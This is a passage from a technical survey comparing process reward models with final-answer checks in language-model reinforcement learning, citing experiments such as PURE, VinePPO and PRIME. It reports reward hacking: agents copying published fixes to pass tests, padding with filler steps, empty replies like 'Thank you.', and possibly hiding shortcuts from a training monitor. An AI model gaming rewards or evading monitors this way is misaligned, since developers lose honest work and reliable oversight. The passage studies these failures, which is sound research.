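Even so, the tests may check for something other than what the report describes. The Qwen Team found reports of only a few words, reports that relied on private conversations, and tests that required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake, all of which penalize good work. The team built an AI judge that explores each project and assesses whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Measured against human annotations, the judge's F1 scores were above 90 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for whether the tests matched. Filtering out the tasks it rejected improved the trained model on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Bad tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so a low success rate partly reflected faulty rewards and not just difficulty.

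A more serious weakness is that the tests don't check how the agent arrived at its solution. Some agents looked up the published repair instead of working out their own. In one set of training runs, agents retrieved such material in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Rewarding test results alone would make this shortcut more common.

The Qwen Team added a monitor that reviews the agent's commands, the files it opened and its network use. When the monitor detects a forbidden shortcut, it reduces the reward for the tokens involved. Another AI reviewer regularly checks new attempts for shortcuts the monitor does not yet cover. The table gives the average results on three software repair benchmarks; the last row is the sum of the other two.

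| Outcome of attempt | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained with the monitor had a lower total pass rate on the tests than the model trained without it, but a much higher rate of honest repairs. Without the monitor, the total pass rate could keep rising while the rate of honest repairs fell, so developers who watched only the tests would not have noticed the decline.

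The monitor used in training also classified attempts as honest or not, so a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts would have scored well too. Regular updates to the monitor make this less likely but do not rule it out. Still, the result casts some doubt on the simple claim that outcome rewards work better for code. The monitor's penalty is a process reward because it applies to particular actions, and adding it produced better work than the outcome reward alone. The tests continued to provide the positive reward, so the training combined both kinds of reward.

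### Rewards in current models

Verifiers remain the standard source of reward where a program can check the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) recommends simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist model for each field, using fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards suited to that field. The reward depends on length as well as correctness, because DeepSeek varies a length penalty to produce models that reason briefly or at great length.

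The final model learns from these specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher. This replaced the stage in which DeepSeek used to train one model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. The released model therefore acquires much of what the specialists learned from verifiers indirectly, through a training signal that covers every token. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output only a score. Instead, a version of the policy itself grades the work against written criteria.

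Moonshot also rewards tool use that has verifiable results. Its *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, creates other agents and divides a large task among them. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, and the other agents' actions do not enter the objective. This avoids one form of the credit assignment problem. If twelve agents work on a project and it fails, a single outcome reward does not show which of them was responsible, and updating all twelve would penalise the ones that did their part well.

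The Chinese developer Z.ai trained the agents in its GLM-4.5 model with outcome supervision and repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training the successor model with asynchronous reinforcement learning, which lets it keep learning from long and varied interactions, to improve its planning and self-correction. This changes how training handles long tasks but does not suggest a return to learned step scores.

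For agent tasks without adequate tests, the Qwen Team uses AI graders that examine results as directly as possible. To grade a web page, software opens it in a browser, clicks its buttons and fills in its forms. A model then scores the page using recordings of the session and the source code. Graders that saw only the code and still images gave higher scores to longer code, and models trained with them learned to write longer code. The interactive grader avoided that problem and led to better scores on test tasks. For large projects built from a written specification, another agent inspects the finished code over several rounds. Selecting training examples based on that agent's judgements worked better than choosing them at random.

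The leading closed laboratories disclose far less. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google wrote that it had used more computation for reinforcement learning and focused on verifiable rewards and model-generated rewards. It did not give the proportions or compare these rewards with step rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the reward recipes behind their strongest models. Outsiders do not know whether any of the three companies trains on learned step scores or has privately run the large controlled comparison that DeepSeek did not publish.

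## Why learned step scores failed and final-answer checks sufficed

When DeepSeek chose final-answer checks over process reward models, it changed both what the reward covered and how reliable the grader was. Smaller published experiments come closer to separating the effects of these two changes. Their worst failures came from adding up step scores, which let a model increase its reward by writing more steps. Errors in the scores also hurt training, and some of them would affect any learned grader, including one that judged only final answers.

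### Rewards for empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by PPO and tested it on MATH. Every run rewarded correct answers. Some runs also added an ORM's score for the finished solution or a PRM's scores for its steps. With a PRM, the total reward for a solution $s$ to a question $q$ was

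$$R(q,s) = \text{Correct}(q,s) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{\text{PRM}}(q, p_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $p_k$ is the solution up to and including step $k$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the step scores. The PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels, with eight continuations per step.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answers | 30.58% |
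| Correct answers and ORM score | 30.57% |
| Correct answers and PRM scores | 11.16% after one pass through the data |

The ORM made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it estimates whether an answer is right, which the answer check already establishes. The PRM did great damage. The model's solutions grew longer, with more and more steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji.

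In one published sample, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote five short steps that the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and later added steps such as "ready" and "nothing". The rewards for the solution totaled 146.42.

The PRM scored the filler steps shown in the sample between 0.12 and 0.20, far below real work, but any positive score raises the total. At 0.15 per step, 34 filler steps add up to 5.1, which is more than five good steps at 0.95 each (4.75) and more than the 5 that a correct answer earned in the training runs.

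A more accurate grader would not remove this incentive. Even a perfect checker would accept "2 = 2" as a valid step, so a reward that adds up the step scores would increase every time the model wrote it.

### Two ways to cap the total

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, which they called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min\big(r_{\text{PRM}}(q,p_k) - \eta,\; 0\big)$$

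A good step now earns nothing and a bad step costs something, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. The last step gets no step reward, and the one before it keeps its whole score. If $v_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, the rewards are

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = v_k - v_{k+1} \;\; (k \le K-2), \qquad r_{K-1}^{\text{delta}} = v_{K-1}, \qquad r_K^{\text{delta}} = 0$$

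Adding up these rewards cancels every score except the first. The table shows both repairs applied to the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.9 for Clip.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 useful steps at 0.95 | 4.75 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 150 filler steps at 0.95 | 142.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5 useful steps at 0.95, then 150 filler steps at 0.15 | 27.25 | −112.5 | 0.95 |

Delta's subtraction may look backwards, since a step earns more when the next one scores worse. But PPO credits each step with later rewards as well as its own, and the later scores cancel here too. Before the final step, the credit for step $k$ comes to

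$$\alpha\, r_{\text{PRM}}(q,p_k) + \text{Correct}(q,s)$$

Each step therefore receives credit for its own score and the correctness of the answer, but not for the scores of later steps. This makes the step scores myopic in the same sense as in *MONA*. The method as a whole is still not a process-based objective, because every step receives the correctness reward and the PRM's labels depend on final answers.

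With both repairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 31.44%, compared with 30.58% for correctness alone. Gao and colleagues then tested the combination on six models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the models sampled their answers at random, accuracy on MATH was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than with correctness alone. When they always chose the most probable token, one of the six did slightly worse. Gains this small could partly be noise, but the PRM no longer ruined training.

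Simpler repairs did not work as well. Gao and colleagues padded a solution and checked whether its reward rose. Adding nonsense still raised the reward under a fixed penalty per step, and repeating the final sentence many times still raised it when the score was divided by the number of steps. They also normalized the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* had done, but accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes through the data to 12.36% after five. Adding steps that score above the average still increases the total reward after normalization, which may be why *DeepSeekMath*'s improvement did not carry over to this longer run.

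### Using the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that selection and training combine a PRM's scores in different ways. Best-of-N selection often judges a solution by its lowest step score, so one bad step is enough to reject it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores, so several good steps can outweigh a bad one. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training as well. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

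$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose a solution begins with three planning steps that each score 0.9 and then makes two errors. Before any baseline is subtracted, the two methods assign this credit:

| Step | Score | Credit by summation | Credit in PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Second plan | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
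| Third plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| First error | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Second error | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, even though the solution failed. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained this way learned to plan instead of calculate. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it listed seven steps that someone might take but never put in a number.

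PURE makes every step up to the worst one less likely. Training on a final-answer check does nearly the same to a solution with a wrong answer, but it also makes the steps after the worst one less likely. PURE makes step scores safer to train on partly by reducing them to a single score for the whole solution, which is what a final-answer check gives.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight:

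$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score, and the rest of the training code can stay the same. Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1, which gives the first error in the example about 99% of the weight.

They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The first model used only the PRM, the second used only final-answer checks, and the third used the PRM on every problem plus final-answer checks on a randomly chosen tenth of them. The table gives each model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

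| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with the process reward model (PRM) alone worked about as well as training with answer checks alone, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH problems with about 30% as many training steps. This is direct evidence that step scores don't always produce worse models, at least for small models and short runs.

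The figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show any later decline. The PRM-only average of 49.3 doesn't match the five scores listed for that model, which average 48.3. The combined method's 53.3 average depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and answer checks alone scored 60.0. On the other four tests, the combined method averaged 46.0 and answer checks alone averaged 45.3. For the other two base models, the combined method still led by about 3.5 points without AMC23.

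When Cheng and colleagues added up the same PRM's scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The way the scores were combined determined whether training collapsed or produced a competitive model. Noisy labels cannot fully explain the collapse, because summing the scores also failed with a PRM trained on human labels.

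### Shortcuts that survived the repair

PURE delayed reward hacking, but all the PRM-only runs eventually ended in it. At about step 270 of one run, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM reading from left to right. It scores each step without access to what follows, and a polite opening remark contains no mistake. More broadly, a grader that checks only for errors could judge every step correctly and still give "Thank you." full marks, because an answer that attempts nothing contains no errors. It would also need to check whether the solution was finished. In the main experiments, checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

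Another shortcut came from how software divides a solution into steps. Cheng and colleagues started a new step at every blank line, so the model could change the number of steps by changing its formatting. One version of their algorithm subtracted the average step score of other answers to the same question from each step's score. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total score of 0.5. A solution with two steps gets 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and one with ten steps gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The model learned to leave out blank lines and write its whole solution as one step, so the parts of the solution could no longer be scored separately. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by using a baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps.

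DeepSeek had already given unclear step boundaries as a reason for abandoning PRMs. In these experiments, the software could identify the boundaries clearly, but the policy controlled where they fell. It could get a higher reward by splitting its work into many steps under one reward function and by merging everything into one step under another.

Answer checks also had a weakness, because even an accurate check could reward a repetitive response if its final answer was correct. In a separate run, Cheng and colleagues combined both kinds of reward but doubled the weight of the PRM. At step 361, some very long and repetitive responses passed the answer check for the first time, and training collapsed four steps later. The researchers tried giving repetitive responses no reward, but the model began repeating itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed. The PRM's doubled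 weight may have encouraged the repetition, so the run doesn't show that answer checks alone would have led to the same collapse.

### Errors in the scores

Safer ways of combining scores cannot supply information that the scores lack, and the scores can be seriously wrong on hard problems. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels recognised only 41.3% of sound solutions as free of errors and found the first error in 12.7% of flawed ones. A PRM trained on human labels did better, at 87.3% and 35.7%. As a reward on such problems, the Monte Carlo-trained PRM would penalise more than half of the sound solutions.

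A PRM is most useful for finding errors in solutions with correct answers, because an answer check misses them. Zhang and colleagues tested these solutions separately, and a PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd* rarely found the errors. It identified the wrong step in 3.8% of the solutions on average, compared with 38.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 53.9% for their own PRM of the same size, which learned only from the filtered examples.

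*SCAN* (2025) traces the noise in these labels mainly to the completer's limitations. A completer also inflates the label of a mistaken step when it corrects the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a language model to detect such corrections and lower the affected labels, then has the PRM revise doubtful labels as it trains. This raised the average F1 for judging steps by up to 27 points.

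Some PRMs had also become outcome graders in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score alone also selected better answers than the product or the minimum of all the scores. If such a PRM fails as a training reward, that is partly evidence against learned predictions of the outcome, even though the PRM scores every step.

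A grader that is accurate at the start of training can also become unreliable as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' PRM learned from another model's ordinary solutions, which are unlikely to contain steps made of one emoji. Cheng and colleagues say that their PRM failed to penalise endless repetition because its training data contained no examples of it. They recommend alternating between training the PRM and training the policy, so that the PRM keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs. Neither team did this, so their experiments don't show how many of the failures it would have prevented.

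### Learning step rewards from final results

A final-answer check avoids most of these problems. It gives one limited reward per answer, however many steps the model writes, and it applies the same rule throughout training. But it doesn't show which steps helped. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies how much this missing information matters.

They consider tasks with $H$ steps in which each step has a true reward and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. With process supervision, the learner sees every step's reward. With outcome supervision, it sees only the total. They prove that a learner can recover good estimates of the step rewards from totals alone, by choosing the rewards whose sums best fit the data:

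$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)\in \mathcal{D}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of recorded attempts, $\tau$ is one attempt, $R$ is its total reward, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. The estimates are good enough to predict how well a new policy $\pi$ would do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the error in the prediction is at most

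$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation to how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, and the recorded attempts chose at random. A policy that always takes the first option makes each choice twice as often as the data does, so $C$ is 2. But it follows its exact sequence of ten choices 1,024 times as often. The theorem shows that the first ratio is enough for outcome supervision, though theorists had generally expected it to depend on the second, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

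Errors in the step estimates can cancel in the total. If the estimates overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, the predicted total is still right. But if different attempts reach the same midpoint by different routes and then continue differently, some will include the overrated step without a later error that cancels it. The predicted totals for those attempts will be wrong, and the fit can then correct the estimates. The proof shows that cancellation cannot hide large errors in well-covered situations.

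The theorem assumes that the data comes from one fixed policy, that the true reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$, and that the data covers the new policy's behavior. None of these conditions quite describes R1-Zero, which generated new data as it learned. The coverage condition is especially hard to meet with language models. A model's state at any point is the whole text so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models that write token by token, coverage of single actions becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences. Guarantees for process supervision depend on the same coverage coefficient, so the comparison still holds formally, but both guarantees become too weak to be much use in practice.

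The theorem also does not rule out differences that grow as a power of $H$. For one algorithm, Jia and colleagues' guarantee with outcome data requires up to $H^3$ times as many examples as the original guarantee with step rewards, or up to 8,000 times as many for a task with twenty steps. The real difference may be much smaller, because both guarantees are upper limits on how many examples the algorithm needs.

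The theorem is best read as showing that sparse rewards are not hopeless in principle, and it covers only step rewards that add up to the outcome. An overseer may judge whether a step is acceptable partly by things that never affect the outcome, and no amount of outcome data would reveal that judgement.

### Rewarding progress instead of promise

Jia and colleagues also prove a result about step rewards that developers calculate from outcomes, as in Monte Carlo labelling. Let $\mu$ be the policy that completes a solution from a given point. Its Q-function, $Q^\mu(s,a)$, is the expected final reward after taking step $a$ in situation $s$ and letting $\mu$ continue. Its value function, $V^\mu(s)$, is the expected reward if $\mu$ also chooses that step. The advantage function is the difference between them:

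$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

A soft Monte Carlo label estimates $Q^\mu$, which measures how promising the position is after a step. The advantage measures how much better or worse that step is than what $\mu$ would normally do. Jia and colleagues show that adding up the advantages gives every policy $\pi$ its true expected reward minus a constant:

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

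The constant doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy under one reward is also the best under the other. This holds for any $\mu$, even a poor one. If the advantage estimates are slightly wrong, the resulting policy may be slightly worse, again depending on coverage.

Adding up values of the Q-function has no such guarantee, as Jia and colleagues show with a two-step example, restated here as a mathematics problem. Suppose a model must choose between two methods. With the first, a good continuation always succeeds and a bad one always fails. With the second, a good continuation succeeds two-thirds of the time and a bad one half the time. The completer $\mu$ prefers the first method but always continues badly. The table shows the rewards for choosing each method and then continuing well.

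| Method | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-values favour the second method, although the first is better. They count the second method's early promise as a reward and then count its final success as well. The advantages match the true chances of success exactly. (Here the constant is zero, because $\mu$ itself always fails.)

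The same double counting explains why filler steps raise the reward so much. If a solution has a 95% chance of success, a filler step that leaves the chance unchanged has a Q-value of 0.95 and an advantage of about zero. Adding 150 such steps raises the total reward by 142.5 if each step's reward is its Q-value, but by almost nothing if it is the advantage. Much of the trouble with automatic step scores therefore came from repeatedly rewarding how promising a position was instead of rewarding progress.

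### Step judgement without step labels

Developers would have less need for a separate step grader if outcome training also taught models to recognise bad steps. *Is PRM Necessary?* tested whether it does by asking reasoning models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7. The best dedicated PRM scored 78.3, although it had more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size and family as QwQ-32B scored 49.3.

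The finished models differ in many ways, and DeepSeek-R1 was also fine-tuned on selected solutions. The study therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final-answer rewards and tested it during training. The model got better at both solving problems and finding errors. On the GSM8K and MATH parts of the test, error-finding improved sharply in the first 80 training steps, before problem-solving had improved as much. Some of this early improvement may only reflect the base model learning to follow the judging instructions. The continued improvement on harder problems is better evidence that outcome training developed real skill at finding errors.

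Solving and judging also tended to go together on individual problems. When DeepSeek-R1 could solve a problem, it correctly judged someone else's solution 82% of the time, compared with 69% when it could not. Hard problems are harder both to solve and to judge, which would produce some of this gap by itself. The model still correctly judged most solutions to problems it had failed to solve.

This helps explain why a single reward at the end was enough. A model that can recognise and fix mistakes while writing out its reasoning supplies some of its own step-by-step feedback.

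These judgements were much less reliable on very hard problems. The study had QwQ-32B grade 64 of its own solutions to each competition problem. For one problem, it approved 55 solutions, of which two were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, of which 10 were correct. Training either model on its own approval would mostly have rewarded wrong answers on this problem. Good scores on ProcessBench also do not show that a model's own reasoning is sound, because finding errors in given solutions is different from avoiding them.

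### How much of the failure came from grading steps

The table shows whether each cause would also affect two other graders: a learned model that judges only final answers, and a hypothetical checker that perfectly judges whether each step is valid.

| Cause of failure | Learned grader of final answers | Perfect checker of single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores add up as steps multiply | Not affected | Affected |
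| The policy controls where steps begin and end | Not affected | Affected |
| An unfinished answer contains no errors | Mostly not affected | Affected |
| Labels are wrong | Less affected, since answer checks supply the labels | Not affected |
| The policy writes things the grader has never seen | Affected | Not affected |

The causes in the first three rows are specific to grading steps. They did damage the fastest, but developers can largely repair them by combining scores differently and checking some final answers. The cause in the last row applies to learned graders in general. Wrong labels are partly specific to step grading, because outcomes in mathematics are easy to label but steps are not.

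The evidence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that outcome rewards succeeded because they scored outcomes. Final-answer checks also applied an accurate rule, gave a reward that padding could not increase, and needed no retraining. When Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive to pad, a PRM that had no access to answers trained models about as well as the checks did.

That success was brief by the standards of large training runs. PURE and R1-Zero both used 512 answers per training step. PURE's PRM-only run had produced about 138,000 answers when reward hacking began at step 270, while R1-Zero's training continued to about 5.3 million. A developer training on a PRM alone for that long would probably have to retrain the PRM many times, a serious practical disadvantage even if each version works well at first.

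Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues trained a model on an ORM's scores alone. Such a run would show how long a learned grader of final answers remains useful under the same conditions. If it also failed after a few hundred training steps, most of the remaining weakness would come from using a learned grader rather than from grading reasoning steps. Process-based objectives would still not be competitive, because an overseer's approval usually has to come from a person or a learned model, and neither is as reliable as comparing two numbers.

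## Step-level signals that improve on outcome-only training

In several experiments on mathematics and code since 2024, researchers trained a better model by adding a signal for individual steps to a final-answer check than by using the check alone. PURE, Clip and Delta did this by combining step scores more safely. Other methods change the source of the scores, using the final answers themselves, a known solution or another model. The source also helps determine whether a method counts as a process-based objective.

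These experiments were much smaller than DeepSeek's. The largest language model in them had 9 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero.

### Fresh continuations from the current model

PPO normally uses a second network to estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced that network with sampling. At each step of a solution, the current policy writes several new continuations, and a program checks their final answers. The share that are correct estimates the value of that point, and a step's advantage is the change in value:

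$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $R_k$ is 1 if continuation $k$ reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If six of eight continuations succeed before a step with an error and only two of eight succeed after it, the step gets −0.5. GRPO would give it the same advantage as every other step in the solution.

Monte Carlo labelling uses the same kind of continuations to train a PRM, but VinePPO uses them directly. The policy therefore has no learned grader to exploit, and the estimates always reflect the current policy. The extra sampling slows each training step, but VinePPO still needed only about a third as much time as PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two-thirds as much with a 7-billion-parameter one.

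VinePPO is best understood as outcome training with better credit assignment. It keeps the same objective as ordinary reinforcement learning but estimates the policy's advantages with less noise. *Rewarding Progress* points out that rewarding steps by the policy's own advantages leads to the same update as rewarding final answers, because ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates those advantages.

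Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute. AttnRL, a method from *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts new continuations from only two of the most influential steps. It identifies influential steps by using the model's attention weights to measure how strongly later parts of a solution draw on each earlier step. On six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% with AttnRL and 66.3% with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2% and 55.0%, respectively.

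Step-level credit probably accounts for only part of that gain. TreeRL, an earlier method that calculates step advantages the same way, averaged 66.9% on the larger model, just 0.6 points above GRPO. AttnRL also chose better places to branch, sampled less on easy problems and filled its training batches with answers that had nonzero advantages. An outcome-only method could use some of these improvements too.

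### Progress measured by a different policy

If the policy's own advantages add nothing new on average, a step reward has to bring in information from elsewhere. *Rewarding Progress* gets it from a prover, a separate policy that tries to finish the solution from each step. The total credit for step $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The first term is the chance that the policy in training, $\pi$, reaches the correct answer after the step. The second is how much the step changes the prover $\mu$'s chance of success, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.

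The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails before and after almost every step, so it detects no progress. A very strong prover also detects little progress, because it can solve the problem even after a useless step, such as restating the question.

Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and the prover is a version of the policy that makes several attempts and keeps a correct one if it finds any. With four attempts, the prover's chance of success rises from 34% to 59%, a gain of 25 percentage points compared with the policy's 10. With 32 attempts, its chance rises only from 97% to almost 100%. In the paper's search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, four attempts likewise worked better than two or 32.

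The researchers then trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A learned model predicted the prover's progress, so training did not require generating new continuations for every step. Both models scored over 7% higher than versions trained on outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to match those versions' accuracy. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs in reinforcement learning had gained only 1 to 2%.

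The best prover for both policy sizes was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Each policy became better than this prover within a few updates but continued to benefit from it, so the gain did not depend on copying a stronger model. According to the paper, progress rewards help because they improve exploration. If a solution starts well but ends in a wrong answer, an outcome reward penalises all of it, whereas a progress reward still reinforces the useful opening. The policy can then try that opening again and continue differently.

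Results from repeated attempts at each problem support this explanation. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its answers had become too similar. The model trained on progress stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-trained one.

Rewarding the policy for a strong prover's chance of success, rather than for progress, also failed here. The policy learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

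### Step rewards learned from outcome labels

A progress model still needs many continuations for its training data. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided them with a method called PRIME, which learns a reward for every token from final-answer labels alone. The reward model is itself a language model, and the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

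Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ scales the reward. A token receives a positive reward if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than the fixed copy does. With Cui and colleagues' value of 0.05 for $\beta$, a token with probability 0.6 under the reward model and 0.2 under the fixed copy receives 0.05 × log 3, or about +0.055. If the reward model's probability is 0.1 instead, the token receives about −0.035.

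PRIME learns token rewards from labels on whole answers, without labels for individual tokens. It adds up the token rewards in an answer, converts the total into a probability, and trains the reward model to predict whether the answer was correct. To give correct answers higher totals, the reward model has to make their tokens more likely than the fixed copy does, so tokens that appear mainly in correct answers tend to gain the most.

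*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposed this idea and also reported training the reward model on step labels from *Math-Shepherd*. The step labels brought no further improvement, perhaps because they too were derived from final answers.

At each training step, the policy generates four answers to each of 256 problems. A verifier grades the answers. The grades are used to update the reward model, and the token rewards and grades together are used to update the policy. The reward model is therefore updated along with the policy, as Cheng and colleagues had recommended for PURE. Cui and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training another reward model in advance on 500,000 extra examples. When they held it fixed, its accuracy started high but fell as the policy changed, while reward models that they kept updating became more accurate.

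"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compares its method, PRIME, with outcome-only training on a 7-billion-parameter model. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on five mathematics tests and two programming tests. The paper gives an average of 36.9% for outcome-only training, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead was 2.9 points rather than 4.1. The two methods tied on AIME 2024, and PRIME led on the other six tests.

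A PRIME training step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for outcome-only training. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same rate of correct answers on the training problems, so it took about half the time overall. It stayed ahead in longer training, by 3.7% after 800 steps and by 4.4% in a run with 16 answers per problem.

PRIME's 800-step run sampled about 819,000 answers, whereas PURE's PRM-only run began reward hacking after about 138,000. However, PRIME had the advantage of a verifier checking every answer, and R1-Zero's run was more than six times as long as PRIME's. The results show that step-level rewards can stay useful well beyond the point where a fixed grader failed, but not that they would improve a run as large as R1-Zero's.

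### A fixed grader with limited influence

Updating the grader is not the only way to limit its mistakes. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, kept a 7-billion-parameter PRM fixed and restricted how much it could reward wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, averages the PRM's step scores over each solution, with a penalty for sudden changes in confidence. It then subtracts the average score of all the wrong answers to the same question from each wrong answer's score:

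$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if answer } i \text{ is correct} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if answer } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

One example asks for the largest possible value of a fraction with four variables. The model wrongly assumed that all four variables must be equal, then reasoned fluently to the wrong answer, 3/4. The process reward model scored the solution 0.736. Other wrong answers to the question averaged 0.643, and subtracting that average left this one with a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

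PROGRS reached 74.9% on a 500-problem selection from MATH, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that generated eight answers per problem. Outcome-only training with 16 answers per problem reached 69.7%. On AMC 2023, a smaller competition test, PROGRS scored 59.0% and outcome-only training scored 52.0%. Each figure is an average over ten random seeds, so the gain on MATH is unlikely to be luck.

PROGRS's improvement may not come entirely from the step scores. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update, which would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every answer. But they subtract it only from wrong answers, which also pushes the policy towards correct ones, so PROGRS gives correctness more weight than the outcome-only baseline does. The policy may also have benefited from learning from a PRM several times its size.

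### Matching a known solution

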